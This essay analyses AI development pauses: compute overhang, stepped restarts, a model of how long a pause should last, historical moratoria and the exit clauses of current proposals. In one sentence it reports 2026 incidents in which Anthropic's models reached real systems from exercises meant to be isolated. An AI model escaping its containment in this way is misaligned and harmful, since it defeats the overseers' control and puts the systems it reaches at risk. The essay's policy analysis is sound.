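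A model in the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives that answer some support. In the model, a leading country halts while a follower is six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up and would still be behind after a six-month pause. But if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. These figures rest on assumptions about a hypothetical race and are not estimates of any real country's position.

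As the end date approaches, companies with idle chips have a strong reason to oppose renewal. Each also knows that its rivals can start the same day, so a company that voluntarily waits a few more months risks falling behind. Supporters of renewal can point to unfinished work, but if the drafters never made finishing it a condition for ending the pause, opponents can reply that everyone agreed to a date. Developers who are sure the pause will lapse also buy hardware for the restart, and the more they buy, the more they lose if the states renew it.

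### How large a jump builds up

Multiplying the improvements in hardware and methods gives a rough estimate of the overhang. For hardware, Nora Belrose, in a passage that PauseAI quotes, uses the record of graphics chips, whose computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that better methods roughly triple what developers can get out of the same computing power each year. After *t* years, a fixed budget therefore buys 2^(*t*/2.5) × 3^*t* times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well developers use it.

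| Length of pause | Gain from hardware | Gain from methods | Effective compute for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 9 times | 16 times |

Belrose also estimated a factor of 16, but for a ten-year pause, because she counted only hardware. Most of the overhang in the table comes from methods, and that part assumes research continues at its normal pace during the pause. Alexander thought a pause would slow research only slightly, since researchers would just have fewer big models to test their ideas on. The two-year figure would fall from 16 to about 5 if the pause halved the yearly rate of progress in methods, and to 1.7 if it stopped that progress. PauseAI would also restrict research on methods and chips, but it expects limits on methods to be harder to enforce because software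 is harder to trace than hardware.

More recent evidence suggests that methods may now be improving faster than threefold a year. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If methods in general progressed twice as fast, the yearly factor would rise from three to nine, and the two-year overhang from 16 to about 140. However, the finding covers only one company, and a pause might also restrict the use of AI in research. The age of the hardware figure matters less, because even if the price-performance of chips now doubled every two years, the overhang would rise only from 16 to 18.

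A fixed budget is a cautious assumption as well. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), cites a finding that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, much faster than chips alone improve. If companies kept enlarging their data centres at that rate, they would end a two-year pause with 16 times the computing power, before any gain from better methods. They might well spend less if they could not train on the new machines.

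The size of the jump at the end of a pause depends on what the pause forbids. A ban on models above a given capability, such as the one in the 2023 letter, holds back the gains from both hardware and methods. A cap on operations per training run holds back only the gains from hardware, so after two years the models trained under it already have the ninefold gain from methods. The jump is smaller when the cap ends only because much of the progress has happened during the pause.

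### Lifting the limit in steps

Suppose the states end a two-year pause gradually, with an overhang of 16 times, or four doublings. Ordinary progress at the rates in the table adds another doubling every six months. If the states let effective compute double every three months, the overhang shrinks by two doublings a year and is gone in two years. In general, after a pause of *T* years, growth at *k* times the ordinary pace takes *T*/(*k* − 1) years to use up the overhang. At double the ordinary pace, the exit lasts as long as the pause, and at triple the pace it lasts half as long.

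Testers need time between steps to study the new frontier models, which can themselves take months to train. If steps are nine months apart, growing at double the ordinary pace means letting effective compute rise eightfold at each step. At the ordinary pace, each step would be only about threefold, but the overhang would never shrink, and anyone who broke the rules could still jump ahead by a factor of 16.

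The states could lift the restriction in steps, with every step fixed in advance and taking effect automatically. This needs no more evidence than a single end date does. If a dangerous ability then shows up in a model with two or three times the effective compute, the authorities might still have a limit to enforce. If the whole restriction lapsed on one day, they would have to impose a new one.

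Gan describes a way to restart that makes use of the overhang. A laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause, at the same speed but some months later. This takes a smaller share of its chips because it has more of them by then. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and a laboratory at full speed uses half of it to make models more capable. After a year's wait, one eighth is enough for the same speed, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety research and customers. However, someone would have to enforce that limit while the laboratory had enough chips to go much faster.

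### How long should the term be?

The choice of length comes down to comparing what another year of research achieves with what another year of waiting costs. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. If developers resume at once, a catastrophe follows with probability *p*₀. Research during the pause reduces that probability at a steady rate *r*, so after *t* years it is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*).

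Each year of waiting also costs a share *c* of the value at stake, for instance through diseases that nobody cures in time. Resuming after *t* years is then worth (1 − *p*(*t*)) × e^(−*ct*), as a share of what immediate and perfectly safe AI would be worth. This expression is largest when *r* × *p* = *c* × (1 − *p*). The left side is the risk that research removes in a year, and the right side is the value that waiting costs. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which it is best to stop waiting:

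*p** = *c*/(*r* + *c*).

The table starts from a 20% risk and a waiting cost of 1% a year. Resuming at once would then be worth 80%.

| Research rate *r* | Time for the risk to halve | Best wait | Risk on resuming | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 months | 3.0 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 6.1 years | 3% | 91% |
| 0.12 | 5.8 years | 8.0 years | 8% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 3.6 years | 17% | 80.3% |
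| 0.04 or less | 17 years or more | None | 20% | 80% |

The longest pause is worthwhile when research moves at a moderate speed, because fast research finishes the work early and very slow research is not worth waiting for. In the fourth row, waiting three and a half years is barely better than not pausing, since it raises the value by only 0.3 percentage points. Overhang weakens the case for pausing further. If each year of waiting added 2% to the risk by making the jump at the end larger, a rate of 0.05 would in effect be 0.03, and no pause would be worthwhile.

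A pause much shorter than the best one can still be worthwhile. At a rate of 0.3, two years would cut the risk from 20% to 11% and achieve about two thirds of the gain from waiting six. So someone who calculates that a longer pause would be best could still reasonably ask for Amodei's year or two. Two years would be the best length at that rate only if each year of waiting meant a loss of about 3.7%.

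People can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about *c*. About 60 million people die each year, somewhat under 1% of everyone alive. Someone who cares mostly about people living now, and who expects AI to cure most diseases, might therefore set *c* close to 1%. Someone who gives equal weight to many future generations might set it at 0.1%, because to them a few years are a small loss. With a research rate of 0.3, the best wait is nearly 14 years if *c* is 0.1%, 2.6 years if it is 3%, and zero if it is above 7.5%.

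McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to solve alignment but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats that a well-aligned superintelligence could remove, such as engineered diseases. On this view, delay tends to help if the risk from AI is large compared with all the other risks combined. Alexander's guess of a 50% risk from other dangers over a century without AI comes to about 0.7% a year if spread evenly. However, he expects those dangers to take a few generations to become acute, so the annual risk from them during a pause in the next few years would be lower.

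### Choosing a term without knowing the research rate

Nobody has measured *r*, and a fixed term commits the states before they learn its value. Suppose they choose six years, believing that *r* is 0.3. They gain about 11 percentage points over resuming at once if they are right, but lose about 5 if research achieves nothing. If the two cases are equally likely, the pause is still worth having, although a higher *c* would reverse that.

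States could set a short term and review it once they have seen how fast the risk is falling, but a review would help only if researchers had better evidence than the expert panel in the earlier example, or if progress turned out much faster or slower than expected. After two years, the risk would be 11% if *r* is 0.3 and still 20% if research has achieved nothing. The panel could only place the risk between 5% and 30%, a range that includes both.

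Gan treats the same uncertainty in more detail, asking what a regulator could still guarantee when nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. The regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling close to 1% per company. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

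In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if no safety research were done. The laboratory therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the delay can add up to a year, so the laboratory has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator must let either the danger or the delay exceed its limit.

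The restart described above does fairly well in this scenario. One version puts all spare computing power into safety. Even at the lowest research productivity at which this version meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under this version. At the higher productivity the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research at the start. Gan takes the key inputs, including the 75%, from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results show how the quantities depend on each other and are not predictions.

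Gan also separates two sources of danger that the simple model does not distinguish. One is the use of models at a given capability, which adds danger every month. The other is training stronger models, where the danger depends on how far developers increase capability, however long they take. A pause removes the second danger for as long as it lasts, but the first keeps building up, so a pause reduces the total danger only if researchers learn enough in the meantime.

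Gan writes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in a 2026 paper, similarly separate risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress. Gan also credits Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026) with the condition for when another month of pause is worthwhile, which compares the safety gained with the exposure to existing models. It has the same form as the stopping rule above, with exposure in place of lost benefits. In one of Bostrom's models, a later pause can be worth more than an early one. That agrees with Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 and with the "surgical pause" that Alexander describes, which would begin just before AI becomes dangerous.

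A surgical pause would also end just before a rival caught up. If China were two years behind, Alexander writes, the right length would be 1.9999 years. He admits that nobody knows how large the lead is or how close the danger is. His limit applies to a country that pauses alone. An agreement with the rival would in principle remove this limit, but Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that such an agreement weakens as the overhang grows. Both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so a side that secretly resumes later in the pause reaches the frozen frontier faster and leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frontier at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more inspection.

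In the same example, after 18.9 months the necessary inspection costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If both sides also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of inspection extends it to 31.8. If inspection costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making. These numbers are hypothetical, like those in the stopping model, where the best wait at a research rate of 0.3 was about six years. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. For a pause that long to last, inspection would have to become much cheaper, or growth in computing power much slower, than Gan assumes.

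## Do moratoria without an end date become permanent?

A pause with no end date avoids a sudden restart on a known day, but critics fear it would stay in place long after the reason for it had gone.

### What the advocates ask for

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known demand for such a pause within days of the 2023 letter. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Yudkowsky named no finding that would end the moratorium, but he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long as the more than sixty years researchers took to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023.

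Yudkowsky also wanted the cap on training compute to fall over time to offset better training methods. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after five years and 1.7 × 10^21 after ten to keep the strongest permitted model from becoming more capable. His rule has no condition for raising the cap. This fits his view of the danger, because raising a cap in small steps assumes that people can survive a mistake and correct it, and he thinks the first mistake with superhuman AI would kill everyone.

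Rob Bensinger, who largely shares this view, called for a global pause of several decades in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), to allow time to build up the field of alignment research and develop less opaque kinds of AI. This gives the pause a goal, but still no test for when the goal has been met. He would also accept a shorter pause, since even six extra months would give governments more time to act.

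Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute comes closest to saying "never". He wants to block the development of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own. His essay proposes adjustable caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. He argues that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, which would be a reason never to build one.

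Yet *The choice before us* (2025), the last chapter of Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human, says that humanity could still decide to go further, given strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two similar conditions. Aguirre does not say how strong the guarantees must be or who would declare the dialogue finished. If his fern analogy is right, nobody could ever give such guarantees, though he has some hope for very different designs with mathematically provable safety properties.

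### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* reviews, argued that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to turn into bans. His examples of moratoria that ended quickly were the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and the FDA's partial halt on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of lasting restrictions were the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he said a 1963 treaty made permanent, and the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing.

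He put the chance of something similar happening to AI at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no predictable expiry that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Legislators could pass such a ban openly, or regulators could make the rules so strict that nobody can comply. He compared the second route to American nuclear power, where building reactors is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. A short pause could also be extended repeatedly. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months, and by the end of June its parliament had voted to give up nuclear power altogether.

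Barnett thinks an AI pause would naturally be extended because nobody knows how to prove a system safe. Supporters of a pause worry most about a model that hides its intentions even under close examination, and he doubts that developers could rule this out within decades, or even centuries, without a breakthrough in interpretability. The growing overhang would also give the people in charge more reason each year to delay ending the pause. This last point is persuasive even if one expects alignment research to go well, because the overhang grows either way.

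Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would be worse than a brief one, partly because it would become harder to enforce. Working from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he expects that about 10^24 operations will eventually be enough to train a human-level system. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. If the price halves every two and a half years, it will fall to about $60,000 after a decade and $1,000 after 25 years. If governments made chips eleven times as expensive, falling prices alone would cancel the increase in less than nine years. Better methods would shorten that time. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halves every nine months, and the two trends together would cancel the increase in about two years.

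Any country that broke the ban could also become enormously rich. Barnett notes that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though countries gain much less from being one. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government and surveillance of ordinary computing, and that the damage to institutions could outlast the pause. He accepts that this would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for one was good enough.

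Barnett also disputes the moral case for very long delays. Some philosophers argue that the future could be so vast that even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth millions of years of waiting. The argument assumes, among other things, that the civilisation at the end of the delay would be as valuable as the one people could build now. Barnett finds this hard to reconcile with the fear that human values are too fragile to pass on to AI, because if values are that fragile, a long delay could change them too.

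In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose relies on Barnett and treats permanent global tyranny as an existential risk in its own right. Both think a global pause would be hard to achieve and dangerous if achieved.

### Would it really last?

Barnett's points about enforcement and permanence conflict, because a ban will end if cheap computing makes it unenforceable. Alexander draws roughly this conclusion. In 2023 an online calculator of AI progress gave him a date of 2040 for transformative AI, and the latest date he could get by restricting everyone's computing power was 2070. He also finds the worry about world dictatorship silly, because treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work, and because voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban once it threatened their laptops. Still, a thirty-year delay would meet Barnett's definition of an indefinite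 pause, which requires only ten years. Alexander is not completely reassured either, and points out that California has come close to banning new houses without a police state, which few people would have thought possible a century ago.

David Manheim, who wants a lasting system of controls, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not accept that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once everyone agreed it no longer mattered. He sees a real possibility that research during a moratorium will convince experts that AI is safe in specific situations. Regulators could then allow those forms of AI and keep prohibiting the rest. He also thinks most people who are pessimistic about alignment are open to evidence that specific systems are safe. But in a reply to Bensinger, he was "incredibly skeptical" that researchers would solve safety during a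 pause.

Manheim's answer works if the evidence persuades nearly everyone. The panel in the earlier example could only narrow the risk to between 5% and 30%, and people who disagree about the danger would interpret such a report differently. Several past moratoria continued while the parties disagreed about whether they were still needed.

### How nine moratoria ended, or didn't

| Moratorium | Stated exit condition | What ended it or kept it going | Duration |
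|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1958 | For the US and Britain, one year from 31 October 1958, renewable if the Soviet Union also refrained and treaty talks made progress | The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 | Nearly three years |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | An international conference to assess the hazards, and procedures to contain them | The Asilomar conference in February 1975; US guidelines followed in June 1976 | Seven months |
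| New nuclear plants in California, June 1976 | A finding that a federally approved, demonstrated way to dispose of the waste exists | No such finding | Fifty years, still in force |
| Commercial whaling, agreed July 1982, in effect from the 1985/86 season | A review by 1990; any new catch limits need a three-quarters majority | No such majority | Forty years, still in force |
| Germany's oldest reactors, March 2011 | Three months, for a safety review | Parliament voted on 30 June 2011 to phase out nuclear power | Became permanent |
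| US funding of gain-of-function research, October 2014 | Adoption of a new federal policy | A review procedure adopted on 19 December 2017 | Three years and two months |
| Facial recognition for US police, June 2020 | Amazon: one year. Microsoft: a national law | Amazon extended its pause until further notice in May 2021; Congress passed no such law | No announced end |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | A list of measures, published in April | OpenAI carried out enough of them for access to return on 28 April | Four weeks |
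| US funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, May 2025 | At least until a new policy, due within 120 days | The deadline passed without a new policy | Longer than planned |

People most often cite recombinant DNA as a model for AI. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the group asked colleagues to stop the experiments they thought most dangerous, such as putting genes from animal tumour viruses into bacteria or making bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Other work continued. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many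 protested.

The letter's condition was an international conference to assess the hazards, which Berg and his colleagues could organise themselves. They did so at Asilomar in California the following February. Participants decided, over the objections of some prominent members, that most of the work could go ahead under strict guidelines, although the conference had not established that the experiments were safe. Berg later recalled, in an account published by the Nobel Prize organisation, that they had few data for a scientifically defensible judgment.

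Those guidelines matched precautions to the estimated hazard. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab. Participants agreed that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into official rules in June 1976. It gradually relaxed them from the end of the decade, as researchers gained experience and found no sign of the feared epidemics. Much of the evidence that recombinant DNA was safe therefore came from experiments that a continued moratorium would have prevented.

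This exit depended on containment, which may not work as well for AI. Biologists could study a weakened strain of bacteria and learn something about the normal one. Yudkowsky would object that nobody knows how to weaken a superintelligence, and that if one escaped, there might be nobody left to revise the guidelines. Someone who shares his view of the danger would see Asilomar as a gamble that happened to succeed. The 2026 incidents, in which Anthropic's models reached real systems from exercises meant to be isolated, give his objection some force even for today's models.

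The moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly, followed a similar course but took longer. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS until the government adopted a policy on it. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the health department issued its final procedure, a special review before funding, in December 2017. The review assessed each project's risks and benefits, and officials made no general finding that the research was safe.

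A second pause began in May 2025, when President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research a day before another set of rules was to take effect. The suspension was to last "at least until" his officials had written a replacement for those rules. Barnett could fairly count the first pause as one that ended, but it lasted three years, which is long for a "quick" exit, and the dispute was still unresolved eight years later.

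### A quarter of the votes

Commercial whaling shows how a voting rule can keep a moratorium in place after the technical work is largely done. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. The measure needed three quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of the 32. It looked temporary on paper, because it committed the commission to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider other limits.

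After the review started, the commission's scientists spent years devising a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could take without endangering a stock. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but would not use it until members had also agreed on inspection and enforcement. They never did, and talks had reached an impasse by 2006. By then many members opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so a better estimate of the stocks could not change their votes. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial hunting and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. Norway had already resumed in 1993 under a formal objection, and Iceland did so in 2006 under a reservation.

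If an AI agreement also required three quarters of the votes for any change, just over a quarter could keep the existing rule in place. In 1982 the supporters of a whaling moratorium narrowly won the three quarters they needed. Japan's 27 votes in 2018 were 40% of those cast. That would have been enough to block a new moratorium, but it was far short of what Japan needed to lift the existing one. Japan would also have lost under a simple majority rule, but that rule would give the existing policy much less of an advantage in a close vote.

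Manheim's reply only partly applies here, because the commission's members never agreed that the moratorium had become irrelevant. Its long life is not necessarily a failure, since several species have recovered and people who think killing whales is wrong regard forty years as a success. An indefinite AI moratorium might likewise gain supporters who care more about jobs or human dignity than about safety, and evidence of safety would not address their concerns.

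### A condition nobody could meet

California's ban on new nuclear plants resembles "until proven safe" more closely. The 1976 law allows a new plant only once the state's energy commission finds that a technology for disposing of high-level nuclear waste has been demonstrated and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. In 1978 the commission decided that no such technology existed. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state was protecting itself against the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste.

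Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a national nuclear waste repository in 1987, but local opposition was fierce, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its commercial reactors. A successful repository in another country would not be enough to lift California's ban on new reactors, because the law requires federal approval. Lifting the ban therefore depends on an engineering problem and a national political dispute, and the companies that want to build reactors can't settle either one. The ban did not apply to the Diablo Canyon plant because construction was already under way.

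Legislators can also end a moratorium by dropping or loosening its exit condition. Wisconsin passed a law comparable to California's in 1983, and Kentucky did so in 1984. Wisconsin repealed its restriction in 2016, and in 2017 Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with one for a plan to store the waste safely. Both bans ended after about 33 years without a permanent repository, so an unmet technical condition does not necessarily make a moratorium permanent.

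### When one side resumes

The nuclear test moratorium does not fit Barnett's description very well. The United States and Britain agreed to stop testing for a year from the end of October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later. The United States let its formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959 but still did not test. The pause then had no fixed term, and it lasted until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. The Soviet Union exploded the first bomb of its new series on 1 September and the largest in history on 30 October. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion.

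The treaty that Barnett mentions came two years after the 1958 moratorium collapsed, and it was narrower. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the parties could check compliance, but left underground testing legal, partly because the governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on it. This is the closest parallel in the table to an AI race between great powers. It is evidence against the idea that such pauses become permanent by themselves, since a party that expects a big advantage from resuming can end the pause for everybody.

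### Two moratoria on AI

Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. The order had no end date, but within two weeks the authority published a list of requirements. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, and ask users to confirm their age. Most of this was due by the end of April, and a full age-verification system was due by the end of September. OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

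The authority had also objected that ChatGPT makes false statements about real people. OpenAI said it was technically impossible at the time to correct such errors, and offered to delete the data instead. The authority let the service return anyway and continued its investigation, which ended in a €15 million fine in December 2024. If it had insisted on accurate answers, the suspension could have lasted for years, because models still make such errors. The case concerned privacy in a finished product, so it is limited evidence about training more dangerous models. But the regulator did deal with an unsolved technical problem by accepting a remedy the company could provide.

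The facial recognition moratoria, by contrast, persisted. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped offering its facial recognition tool to police for a year, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell such technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use. Congress passed no such law, and shortly before Amazon's year was up, the company extended its pause until further notice. Both companies had made ending their pauses depend, loosely in Amazon's case, on legislators who had no duty to act. The business was also small for both companies, so waiting cost them little.

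### What the cases support

An end date made little difference to how long these moratoria lasted. Germany's three-month moratorium became permanent, Amazon's one-year moratorium became indefinite, and the one-year suspension of nuclear tests lasted almost three years. The recombinant DNA moratorium had no end date and ended after seven months.

The content of the exit condition seems to matter more. The pauses on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research in 2014 and ChatGPT in Italy required a new procedure for managing risk, and all three ended. California's pause required the solution to a technical problem, the whaling commission's required a supermajority vote, and Microsoft's required an act of Congress. Those three are still in force, or at least have no announced end. If the type of condition made no difference, six cases would split this cleanly by chance only one time in twenty.

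That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the grouping came after the outcomes were known. Another grouping fits equally well. In the three pauses that ended, the people who could meet the exit condition also wanted to resume or were willing to allow it. Berg could hold his conference, the health department could write its policy, and OpenAI could change its website. In the other three, the exit condition depended on people who had no strong reason to meet it. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding fits this second explanation better, since its exit condition was again a new policy, but the officials who had to write it missed their deadline.

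The sample is also small and far from random, because long moratoria stay in the news and many short ones are forgotten. Four of the eight cases ended and four hardened or continued, excluding the 2025 suspension, which is too recent to count. Even if the sample were random, the true share that lasts could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Adding Wisconsin and Kentucky would shift the balance towards pauses that end, while adding the bans on human cloning would shift it back. So the cases cannot confirm or refute Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% for AI. They do show that both outcomes happen, and that requiring proof before a pause can end is risky for anyone who wants it to end.

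A deeper bias may affect which technologies people manage to pause at all. A critic commenting on *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* claimed that nobody in the past 150 years has paused anything even 1% as useful as a nuclear weapon unless a good substitute was available. Another commenter gave the counterexample of vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. One list valued these trials at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The critic replied that a vaccine maker can collect only a little of that value, and that a country without such trials does not end up at the mercy of its rivals.

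The exchange points to a difference between AI and the longest-lived cases in the table. By 1982 few countries still depended on whaling, and California could buy electricity from other sources. Most participants gave up little each year by keeping those moratoria, so a determined minority or an unmet condition was enough to preserve them. The pressure to end an AI pause would increase every year as the overhang grew and the forgone benefits accumulated. An AI pause is therefore more likely than a whaling ban to break, perhaps suddenly and by one side's decision, as the test moratorium did in 1961.

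## Can scientific consensus and public consent decide when a ban is lifted?

The best-known exit condition for an AI ban requires agreement from both scientists and the public. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025 in the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, soon counted more than 50,000 signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

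### The wording of the statement

The signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must give what the statement calls "strong public buy-in". The words "not lifted before" make both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could meet them, keep the ban for some other reason, and still comply. Hardin, who wrote the institute's press release, paraphrases the sentence as a ban "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable". "Until" suggests that the ban ends as soon as the conditions hold. The paraphrase also requires the technology to be safe, while the statement requires scientists to agree that it will be. These requirements differ because scientists could agree and be wrong, or a method could work before most of them believe in it.

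"Will be done" is partly a forecast of how developers will behave. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to control a superintelligence, but it adds a year to training. A scientist could vouch for the method and still doubt that five competing companies would all accept the delay, protect the model from theft and stop if a test went badly. That scientist would have to answer no, mostly because of business and politics rather than computer science. Even a perfectly controllable superintelligence could be unsafe, since its owners could use it to oppress everyone else.

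"Strong public buy-in" could mean a majority of Americans, a majority in every country with a frontier developer, or a majority of the world's population. The signatories set no percentage and do not say whether the public could withdraw its consent halfway through a training run.

Even the banned technology has more than one definition. The statement's preamble, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which would cover considerably weaker systems.

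The signatories also disagree about how strict the statement's safety condition is. Bengio wants scientists to find designs that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, calls the statement a request for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", which would make it something like a licensing rule. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. If so, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the ban would be permanent. The blogger Zvi would accept a very low but nonzero risk.

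### Other "until" clauses

PauseAI (2024) would stop developers from training models stronger than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can subject them to democratic control. Its detailed terms are stricter, because an international agency would approve a training run above the limit only if its safety "can be guaranteed", and would never approve one if alignment proves unsolvable. PauseAI doesn't say how anyone would test for democratic control.

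The limit PauseAI proposed in October 2024 covers any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations of training compute, or has capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4. If governments adopted the limit unchanged now, they would ban companies from training models weaker than those already on sale.

American legislators have instead proposed halting work on AI data centres until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in its gains, and that it doesn't raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A House version of the bill followed in June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version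 of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Sanders's summary includes "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe AI products threaten, while Ocasio-Cortez's refers to long-term economic and social stability. According to Fortune (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

The exit clause, which the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes in full, is more precise than these summaries. The moratorium lasts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that ensures Americans' safety and prosperity and "expressly terminates the moratorium". Without the requirement for express termination, a company could ask a court to rule that a modest AI law was comprehensive enough to end the ban.

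But the three safeguards would not bind a later Congress, because one Congress cannot stop the next from repealing its laws. A new majority could end the moratorium without any safeguards, or pass all of them and leave the moratorium in place. Ending the moratorium, like ending Microsoft's pause on selling facial recognition to the police, would depend on legislators who have no duty to act. Meanwhile, developers could keep training models in their existing data centres.

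| Proposal | Exit clause | Who decides | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody named | Agreement among unspecified experts and an unspecified public |
| PauseAI | "until we know how to build them safely", with democratic control | An international agency | A guarantee of safety for each large training run |
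| Sanders bill | A law that "expressly terminates the moratorium" | Congress | A vote in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto |

In all three, the restriction continues if nobody acts.

### Counting the experts

To apply the consensus test, a regulator would have to decide who counts as an expert, what to ask them and how many must agree. Surveys of AI researchers show how much these choices matter.

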